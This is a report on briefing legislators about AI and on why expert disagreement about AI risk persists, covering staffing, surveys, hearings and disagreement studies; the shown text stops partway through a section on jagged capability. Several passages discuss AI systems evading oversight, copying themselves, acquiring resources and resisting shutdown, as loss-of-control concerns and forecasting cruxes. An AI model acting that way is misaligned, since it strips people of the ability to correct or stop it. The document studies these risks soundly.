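# Why public debate about AI risk stalls on technical detail, and how to brief policymakers who are not specialists

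## How legislators learn about AI

Legislators have to vote on artificial intelligence (AI), a fast-changing technical subject in which most of them have no training. The need to brief them grew quickly after OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports 88 AI-related bills in the US Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, plus another 191 in state legislatures in 2023, of which 14 became law that year.

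A briefing can be a meeting or a document, and it can come from an official adviser, a company, a scientist or a campaign group. A staffer employed by the legislator or a committee reads the document first and decides what to pass on, so the legislator often never sees the document itself. AI is harder to brief on than most subjects because the experts disagree so widely. Some warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, while others think such warnings distract from harms people already suffer, or from the economic gains.

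### Frontier models, agents and "AI risk"

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, which developers train rather than program line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers, and use a training procedure that changes those numbers until the network, given enormous amounts of text, predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Because developers can measure what the finished model does but can explain only a little of why it does it, much AI policy relies on testing.

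A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the leading model of 2023 would not qualify now. Lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have used the computing power used in training as a proxy, although it does not measure what a model can do. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies the term to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train, while the European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 pose a "systemic risk".

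An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little human instruction, using tools such as a browser or a command line, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The same model may run both. An agent that has to repair a faulty program will read the files, write a change, run the program, look at the error message and try again, perhaps for hours. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, spoke in 2025 of agents that complete tasks "with only limited human instruction". In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez offers Kyle's wording to others who brief parliamentarians. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a British group that campaigns on the danger of extinction from AI.

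"AI risk" has no agreed scope. A briefing from the House of Lords Library, the research service of the UK's upper house, lists data privacy, bias, misinformation and cyber security, and has a separate heading for autonomous AI and loss of control. Loss of control means harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people running it, in ways they cannot readily stop, whereas misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The Library wrote the briefing for a question in the Lords about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that future autonomous systems might evade human oversight. Other people use the term for job losses or electricity demand, so a staffer who requests "something on AI risk" may be asking about anything from a hiring tool to human extinction.

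### Who does the reading

A member of the US House of Representatives can draw on staff in three places. Personal office staff work for that member alone and handle everything from constituents' letters to floor votes. Committee staff specialize in one field, such as science or the armed services, and they draft bills and find witnesses. Leadership staff work for the Speaker and the other party leaders, who largely decide which bills come to a vote.

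Congressional committees, where specialists are most likely to work, have lost staff. The Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (2023) lists 8,831 House staff in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023, an increase of under 5%. Over the same period, staff shifted from committees to personal offices, and leadership offices grew. In written testimony to the House, Noveck (2025) put committee staff at roughly 40% below their 1980 level. She added that in-house expertise at Congress's three main support agencies (the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office) had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Meanwhile, Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, or about 150,000 for each voting member.

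Noveck also points to *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' practice of deferring to a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute. Before the decision, Congress could write laws loosely and leave the technical detail to agency specialists. It now has more reason to get the detail right itself, with fewer people to do it.

Members of Congress have few staff to cover many policy areas. Federal law allows a House member 18 permanent employees and up to four others. The U.S. House of Representatives (2021) estimated that an average of seven employees work in a member's district offices. That leaves about eleven permanent staff in Washington, some of whom handle scheduling or press. Each legislative assistant covers several policy areas, according to PolicyRisk, a website that describes how congressional offices work. A senator's legislative director may have eight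 to twelve such assistants, and a House member's director has fewer. Reliable counts of issues per staffer are scarce, but if four people in an office covered legislation, each would have to follow about five of the House's 20 standing committees. The staff are also young, with an average age of 27 according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), though that figure comes from an announcement about an informal poll.

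British legislators have even less help. According to García Martínez, a member of the House of Commons has three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly on constituency cases, and a member of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislature has two to four. Some members of the House of Lords have no staff.

### What they know already

García Martínez met more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and judged that 80 to 85% of them were "only somewhat familiar" with AI. Most of those had occasionally used a chatbot, for instance to help with a speech, and their staff knew slightly more. This estimate is a campaign group's impression from its own meetings, not the result of a test. The sample consists of people who agreed to a briefing, perhaps because they were interested in AI or because they were aware that they knew nothing about it.

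Independent surveys had similar findings, but they are older or concern other officials. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% of the members of the Commons polled by YouGov felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. The news site DIGIT reported that the sample was representative, with just over 100 MPs, and that 69% had no confidence in the existing regulators to govern AI. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about a thousand elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 2023. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI right then, 52% said no and 30% said yes. These surveys measure how informed people feel, which is a loose guide to what they know, and all of them predate the ordinary use of AI agents.

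No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to test what national legislators know about AI. The recent polls cover habits and opinions. In Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), most of the 40 state legislators who answered said they used AI in their work, yet 38% had not decided whether government should use it more. Most Democrats (73%) wanted federal regulation, while Republicans were split between state (40%) and federal (28%). Forty replies are limited evidence, but they suggest that legislators can use AI every week and still be undecided about policy. The clearest recent evidence of demand for training comes from Zambia, where the National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) reports that 59% said they understood the ethical issues and 47% the privacy issues, while 92% asked for continuous training.

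### Official sources of advice

Hearings are the best-known way for legislators to learn about AI. A committee invites witnesses, who submit written statements and then answer questions, usually for five minutes per member. Members can add to the record after the hearing ends. For the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), a subcommittee hearing on the future of AI, one member put into the record a Google article about an AI agent that designs algorithms, and another sent a witness further questions in writing. Five-minute turns work well for getting an answer on one point but poorly for finding out why two witnesses disagree.

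The Congressional Research Service writes reports for members of Congress and answers their requests in confidence. The House of Commons and House of Lords libraries do similar work in the UK. These research services summarise existing research and have to cover every subject that comes before their legislatures.

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency devoted solely to technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office produced about 750 studies, many of them long, which set out policy options and left the choice to members. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it as part of spending cuts. Critics had said the office was slow and duplicated work available elsewhere. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would take little more than an appropriation.

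The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since taken on part of the task. It began technology assessments as a trial in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Its work on AI ranges from two-page explainers to full studies. People who want the old office back object that an auditor's main job is to check how agencies spend money, and that a bipartisan board of members no longer chooses the studies.

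The UK kept its equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which dates from 1989 and serves both houses. POST typically publishes notes of about four pages, which outside experts review before publication. It also places doctoral researchers in Parliament for a few months at a time. *Governance of AI* (2024), a House of Commons select committee report, lists a POST fellow among the committee's staff.

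Governments have also built expert bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models, sometimes before release, so they have evidence that no parliamentary library can produce. Both belong to the executive and serve ministers or the administration first, so legislators must rely mostly on what the two bodies publish. Their priorities can also change with the government. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites the renaming of the American body, formerly the AI Safety Institute, as one sign that policy is shifting.

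Seminars and one-off events fill some of the gaps. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited senior congressional staff to a seminar on AI, according to a filing published by the House Committee on Ethics (2026). At Westminster, researchers brief members in person during an annual Evidence Week. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes one such briefing, on whether Britain can count on using the most advanced foreign models. It took place a day before a Commons committee reported on the same worry. Wilson (2026), of the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, asked Congress for $1 million to set up a nonpartisan House office that would train members and staff. Her proposal mainly concerns how Congress adopts technology in its own work, rather than how to judge the dangers of a frontier model.

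### Asking the chatbot

Staff who cover five subjects and have no specialist to consult have started asking AI models instead. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Six in ten used AI daily, and 27% said it had informed their views on a topic, up from 17% a year before. That put AI level with experts and web searches.

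The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, reports that one House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives, and compares it to sitting with an expert who may not be entirely correct. Staffers told the reporters that the tools sometimes invent bills. House guidance forbids putting constituents' details into a chatbot or letting one finalise legislation, but most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. When the subject is AI, a further problem is that the companies Congress might regulate also make the chatbots that offices use to learn about it. Anyone who sends an office a two-page note on AI should assume that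 a staffer will paste it into a chatbot and read the summary.

### Two attempts to teach a room

Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, planned a series of AI Insight Forums for senators, the first of which took place in September 2023. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* describes it as the first of ten, intended to educate lawmakers about the technology's opportunities and risks. Schumer's side had said that Congress was "starting from scratch", which the Fund disputes because legislators had dealt with AI before. The format still made sense, because each committee hears its own witnesses, while the forums put the same speakers in front of any senator who came.

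Guests at the first session, which was held behind closed doors, included Elon Musk, the heads of Meta, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, and union and civil-rights leaders. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). The series ended that December after nine sessions, and nobody appears to have measured what the senators learned. Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap the following May.

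The House held a more open event on 16 April 2026, when two subcommittees of its Oversight Committee met for a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The chairmen's notice, *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026), listed the topics as economic growth, defence, and the shortages of chips, skilled labour and energy that hold the industry back. The six listed speakers included executives from the tractor maker John Deere and a manufacturing firm, and the public could watch online. Burlison opened by urging leaders to embrace the technology, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026).

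The members raised many different subjects. The news agency AP reported that one was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about a ban on using AI to put a real person's likeness into pornography. A third feared that an AI system with moral scruples might stop American forces from using lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked about the use of AI in the war with Iran, then about AI's energy use and effect on the climate. Burlison wanted to know how a congressional district could attract AI firms. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Many members worried about Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because it appeared to be good at breaking into computer systems.

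These questions have little in common beyond the word AI. The pornography question concerns criminal law and existing tools, and the climate question concerns power stations. Crane's question depends on forecasts about systems that do not yet exist, and AI developers disagree about the answer. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, had prepared points on productivity. In ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), he argues that productivity growth one percentage point a year above the baseline would make the American economy 22% larger by 2045. He also ended up giving the members his opinion on human extinction. "I don't think it's going to kill us," he said, and then asked them to fund AI safety research seriously because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work."

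## What the experts are disagreeing about

Atkinson told the House roundtable that he did not think AI would kill us, but he did not give the members his reasoning. If another witness had asserted the opposite just as briefly, the members could have chosen between them only by deciding whom they trusted. A briefer can help by finding the specific claim that one witness accepts and the other rejects. The briefer has to do this before explaining anything, because more data will settle some disputes but make no difference to others.

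### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. If a senator proposed requiring companies to have a licence to train the largest AI models, the case for the bill might include a premise of each type.

| Type | Example from the case for a licence | What can settle a dispute about it |
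|---|---|---|
| Fact | Companies already find dangerous abilities in their models before release | Data, such as test reports |
| Forecast | Within ten years AI systems will do most research better than people | Time, with partial evidence along the way |
| Causal claim | Licensing makes companies more careful | Research, such as experiments or comparison with other licensed industries |
| Definition | An AI agent that ignores an order to stop counts as "loss of control" | Translation: each side restates its claim without the disputed term |
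| Value | A lower chance of disaster is worth slower progress in medicine | Bargaining |

Forecasts are hard for legislators to use because a vote usually comes before anyone can tell which forecast was right. A briefer can still ask each side what it expects to see in the next year or two, and report back later on what happened. Causal claims are easier to study before a vote.

Experts waste a lot of time on differences in definition that are simple to fix. If one witness uses "loss of control" for any agent that disobeys an instruction and another reserves it for the end of human government, they can argue for an hour about how likely it is without disagreeing about anything. Other disputes are about values, and no experiment can settle how much medical progress to give up for a lower chance of disaster. Legislators know this kind of dispute well and settle it by trading concessions. They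 might agree that the licence will cover only a handful of models, or that it will lapse after five years.

Everyday sentences often mix the types. Someone who calls a model "too dangerous to release" makes both a causal claim about what people would do with it and a value judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

### The podcast study

Koçak and colleagues looked for these premises in the Lex Fridman podcast, on which an AI researcher interviews scientists, executives and writers, typically for two or three hours. They studied episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two they could not obtain.

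Language models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. Two models, one from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, then separately listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them from each summary, labelled every premise by type, and marked whether the guest had stated it or left it unsaid. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two lists with the source and made the final choice.

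The process produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances, and a typical argument had five premises. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models had to infer. Guests stated 91% of their facts and 95% of their forecasts, but left out about a third of their causal claims, 40% of their definitions and 43% of their value judgements. Anyone who prepares a briefing from transcripts or opinion articles will therefore pick up the facts easily but is likely to miss the values.

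To find out where the two sides disagree, Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk (roughly, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster) with each of the 106 pessimistic ones. Removing pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person left 9,182. Most of the speakers had never debated each other. The researchers then used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair, and for 82% of pairs the answer was no.

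For those pairs, the models then looked for the premises that clashed and checked whether each clash would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A clash that would remain is a root disagreement, which is close to what a briefer means by a crux. The table compares each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the arguments for two debates, one about existential risk and one about jobs.

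| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Definition (the remainder) | about 5.5% | about 4% | about 2.5% | under 1% |

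Two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk are over causal claims and forecasts. Guests cited facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them only half as often as the number of citations would suggest. The argument about jobs depends even more on forecasts, mainly about whether new kinds of work will replace the old, as they did after earlier inventions.

Value judgements played a larger role in a third debate, about AI and human relationships, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreement. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that AI companions reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, did not contest her measurements but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good she claimed to be measuring. The sample is small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the larger role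 of values could be due to chance.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One disagreement is about whether people can keep AI under control. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that engineers can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said that the problem of controlling an AI system much more capable than people is unsolvable in the long run.

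LeCun expects such systems to arrive gradually. He says engineers will first build a system as clever as a cat and add safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines safe by refining the design over decades. He also expects many organisations to have advanced AI at the same time, so if one system goes rogue, people can use the well-behaved ones against it. He adds that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures.

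Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, which nobody has managed. A system that rewrites itself can also store parts of its code elsewhere, which would defeat any guarantee about how it will behave. Software companies recover from their mistakes, but he thinks an existential mistake allows no second attempt.

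The models found seven disagreements between the two arguments and classed three as roots. The first is a forecast about whether AI will become more capable slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is causal, about whether having many good AI systems would make a failure recoverable. The third, which the models labelled factual, is whether the historical record of countermeasures applies to a disaster that leaves nobody to take them. The other four would disappear if the two men agreed on the forecast. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men do not disagree about values, since both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

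A staffer will find it much more useful to ask how much warning people would have before a failure, and whether they could recover from it, than to ask "Is AI dangerous?" The first two questions lead to evidence and to policy. For example, a legislator who doubts there will be much warning has a reason to want safeguards early.

A person still needs to check the analysis. The third root does not look like a dispute over facts, since neither man questions the history and they differ only about whether it is a guide to this case. The two conclusions also may not fully contradict each other. An aviation regulator can believe that the risk of a crash is manageable and that nobody can guarantee there will never be one. LeCun and Yampolskiy may differ partly in how much remaining risk they would accept, a value judgement missing from the three roots. Staffers who ask a chatbot to compare two witnesses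 should look for the same kind of omission.

### How far to trust the percentages

The guests of one podcast don't represent everyone who argues about AI. Fridman favours scientists and technologists, and Koçak and colleagues note that discussion on his show tends towards scientific and technical arguments. Trade unionists, bishops and legislators might disagree more about values.

Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 of the summaries. They accepted 196 of the 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. With an earlier version of the system, one or both of them had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. These results are reassuring about the extraction of arguments, but the percentages in the table come from a later step, in which the models decided which premises clashed, what type each clash was and which were roots. The LeCun example suggests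 that those labels are open to dispute.

The comparison with each type's share of premises is also debatable. It assumes that, by default, people would disagree about each type in proportion to how often they mention it. But speakers mention many facts, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion, because nobody disputes them and they make a good starting point. Facts would therefore make up a smaller share of root disagreements than of premises in almost any debate, as they do in all three of these. Koçak and colleagues reasonably reply that the differences between the three debates do not depend on the baseline. A briefer can ignore the baseline and look only at the shares of root disagreements, which show what people are arguing about.

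The more serious worry is that speakers rarely state their values, so anyone studying transcripts could mistake silence for agreement. The study used models to try to infer unstated premises, but those inferences are only as accurate as the models' interpretation of the speaker. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the opponents had weeks to question each other.

### Eight weeks of argument

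That study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

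The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and two specialists in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Both groups read background papers, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

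The two groups barely changed their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result.

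The participants also looked for near-term cruxes, which were questions that would change people's minds and would mostly have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what their own forecast of catastrophe would be after a "yes" and after a "no". The researchers could then measure how good a crux was by calculating how far apart two people's forecasts would be, on average, once they knew the answer.

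One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them in a way that theory had not, while the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. But for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

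The report gives the example of a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of a "yes" to a certain question at 20%. A "yes" would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.4%. That counts as an informative question, but even a "yes" leaves the sceptic far below 25%. The near-term economic effects of AI, a common topic in public discussion, were not a strong crux for either group.

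The two groups agreed on some of the big questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Their median forecasts for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, were also close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. They disagreed far more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreement about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. All of these disagreements are about forecasts or causal claims, which fits the podcast study.

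The disagreement stemmed from different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group was more willing to rely on them. None of the five types quite covers a dispute about what counts as good evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they counted such disputes as disputes about values when their models could not label them. A briefer should therefore ask each expert both what they believe and what evidence would change their mind.

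The study's 22 participants, half of them recruited through the funder's network, cannot represent expert opinion, and they gave these answers in spring 2023, when AI agents were still experimental. The study is better evidence of how much argument alone can achieve. Usefully for legislators, one of the sceptics said that the policy response to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die should be no different from the response to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Even a large disagreement about the probability may therefore hardly affect how someone would vote.

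### Unfamiliar terms and low concern

A common explanation for scepticism about AI risk is that the sceptics have not read the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and asked how well they knew terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, a system meant to cure a disease and one meant to make money would both do better with more computing power, and neither could achieve its goal if someone switched it off. Researchers who accept the idea expect advanced systems to seek resources and resist shutdown even if nobody built them to do so.

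The survey's abstract and detailed results describe its best-known number differently. The abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. Most of these experts were unfamiliar with a basic idea in the field, but a briefer would be wrong to tell a legislator that four in five AI experts have never heard of it.

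Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were more worried. Among them, 29% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, more than from rejecting its premises. But the correlations are weak. Familiarity with the term had a correlation of -0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

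Causation could also run the other way, since people who think the danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Or a third factor could produce both familiarity and concern. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because they use it at work, and many chose the work because they were already worried. The survey included ten of them, most from the fellowship programme that funded it. Familiarity with the vocabulary was also not a simple measure of expertise, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the rest.

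Field ran a small experiment that comes closer to testing cause. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on how hard it is to give machines the right goals. The fourth was a magazine article that avoided the subject. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they split evenly, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

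The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence on this point. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain the other side's case, and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Unfamiliarity probably explains some people's lack of concern, particularly if they have never thought about the question, but it does not explain why well-informed sceptics remain sceptical. A briefer should therefore not promise that a legislator who learns the vocabulary will become concerned.

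### The Munk Debate votes

A public debate gives the audience much less time. On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds.

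After the debate, the voting system failed and the organisers collected votes by email. Von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, gives the first result as 61% to 39% in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). A reader's comment below it quotes the organisers' later tally of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the opponents of the motion.

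It is hard to learn much from this vote. Nobody outside Munk Debates seems to know how many people voted by email, and those who voted may have differed from those who did not. Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net change. The totals would have looked the same if 20% had switched one way and 17% the other.

The speakers' arguments are more informative than the votes. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun accepted that AI systems more intelligent than people were possible but said that engineers would keep them under control. Mitchell, who was on the same side, thought such systems were not foreseeable and that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. These reasons are incompatible, so a legislator who hears that "sceptics" reject the danger should ask which kind of sceptic is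 meant. LeCun's position depends on engineers succeeding, while Mitchell's would be wrong if progress were fast.

The disagreement was also partly about what it means to say that AI "poses a threat". LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would deal with it, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would deal with it. Both sides could agree that careful engineering was necessary and still vote differently on the motion, much as a fire chief and a householder might disagree about whether fire threatens a city with a good fire brigade.

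An audience's level of concern may reflect who chose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance of extinction or severe loss of human power if AI development went ahead unimpeded. That is far above even the concerned group's estimate in the adversarial collaboration, although the condition that development goes ahead unimpeded must account for part of the difference.

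### Other reasons why debate might stall

The experts who know the technical detail best disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could contain a system that went wrong. Such questions are at the root of the debate about AI risk, which stalls more because nobody has established the answers than because legislators cannot follow them. Clearer explanations will therefore help less than many people who brief legislators assume. A good explanation can usefully show a legislator where the uncertainty lies, but it will not remove it.

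Hidden definitions may cause more trouble than the podcast study implies. They account for only about 4% of the root disagreements on existential risk, but the models had already sorted the conclusions by topic before comparing them, which removes much of the confusion of a live discussion. Even after this sorting, one person could have held both of the supposedly opposed conclusions in 63% of the pairs from the debate about jobs and 74% of those from the debate about relationships. The share of compatible pairs could well have been higher in a discussion as wide-ranging as the House roundtable.

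Conflicting values seem to matter little when experts argue about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. They matter more once somebody proposes a law, because a law leaves some people worse off. Two senators can agree that the chance of disaster is 1% and still vote differently if one of them gives more weight to liberty or to the jobs that an AI company has promised her state. Similarly, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about what follows. They differ over whether the gains will spread by themselves, which is a question of cause and effect, and over whether people harmed by a change that is good on average should get urgent help, which is a question of values. Koçak and colleagues also warn that disagreements over forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity, which would be much harder to settle.

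Distrust of motives is the hardest explanation to assess because none of these studies measured it. The podcast study could not have, since it analysed what speakers said and made no claim about why. Examples of distrust are still easy to find. Von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came with his job at Meta, and one of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations" using AI unethically. Senator Hawley's remark about monopolists at the first Insight Forum is another example. A legislator who cannot check a forecast has to judge the forecaster, so distrust probably does the most damage where the technical questions are most uncertain. In the adversarial collaboration, seeing their own peers change their minds was one of the things most likely to change participants' minds.

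The last explanation is that legislatures fail to act on most subjects, not just AI. In recent Congresses, only about 2% of introduced bills became law. At that rate, three or four of the 181 AI bills that Hatz and colleagues counted in Congress in 2023 would have passed even if every member had fully understood the technology. The comparison is rough, because members introduce many bills only to make a point, and Congress often passes smaller measures as part of larger ones. Still, the low passage rate makes the failure of an AI bill poor evidence that its subject was too technical.

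California and the European Union are a better test of whether expert disagreement prevents legislation. Their legislators heard the same experts disagree about the same questions and still passed laws on the most capable models. Both laws use computing-power thresholds, which avoided part of the technical dispute because a company can apply them without anyone agreeing on how dangerous its model is. Unsettled science may delay a law, and it clearly affected the form of these two.

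More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and their weight will vary from office to office. A briefer can find out which applies by asking a staffer whether the member would support the bill if the disputed technical point were settled, for instance if it were certain that AI systems would improve faster than safety measures. If the staffer says yes, the member's support depends on the technical point, and it deserves most of the meeting. If the member would still vote no, the objection may be the cost, the people behind the bill or the lack of time on the floor, and a better explanation of how AI works will not resolve it.

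## Explaining that AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others

AI systems do some hard tasks well and fail at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers call jagged capability. Legislators and their staff often arrive at a briefing with their own evidence of how good AI is. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A colleague may have read that an AI system proved a mathematical theorem. Both can be right about what they have seen, and a briefer who says so avoids an argument with either.

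Some people conclude from this pattern that AI's weak spots will keep its effects slow and manageable, while others think strength in a few areas is enough to cause serious harm.

### Where the phrase came from

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2023, introduced the phrase in its title and reported an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly gave the consultants no AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short guide to writing instructions for it. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On a management problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

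The experiment used GPT-4, which is long out of date. The researchers also chose the hard problem themselves, so the experiment cannot show how much of a consultant's job AI does badly. The more lasting finding is that skilled people could not easily tell which familiar tasks the AI would get wrong. A staffer who asks a chatbot to summarise a bill and then to count the votes for it has the same difficulty.

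### Why training produces unevenness

AI's abilities are uneven partly because much of the text developers train it on is in English and from Western sources. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

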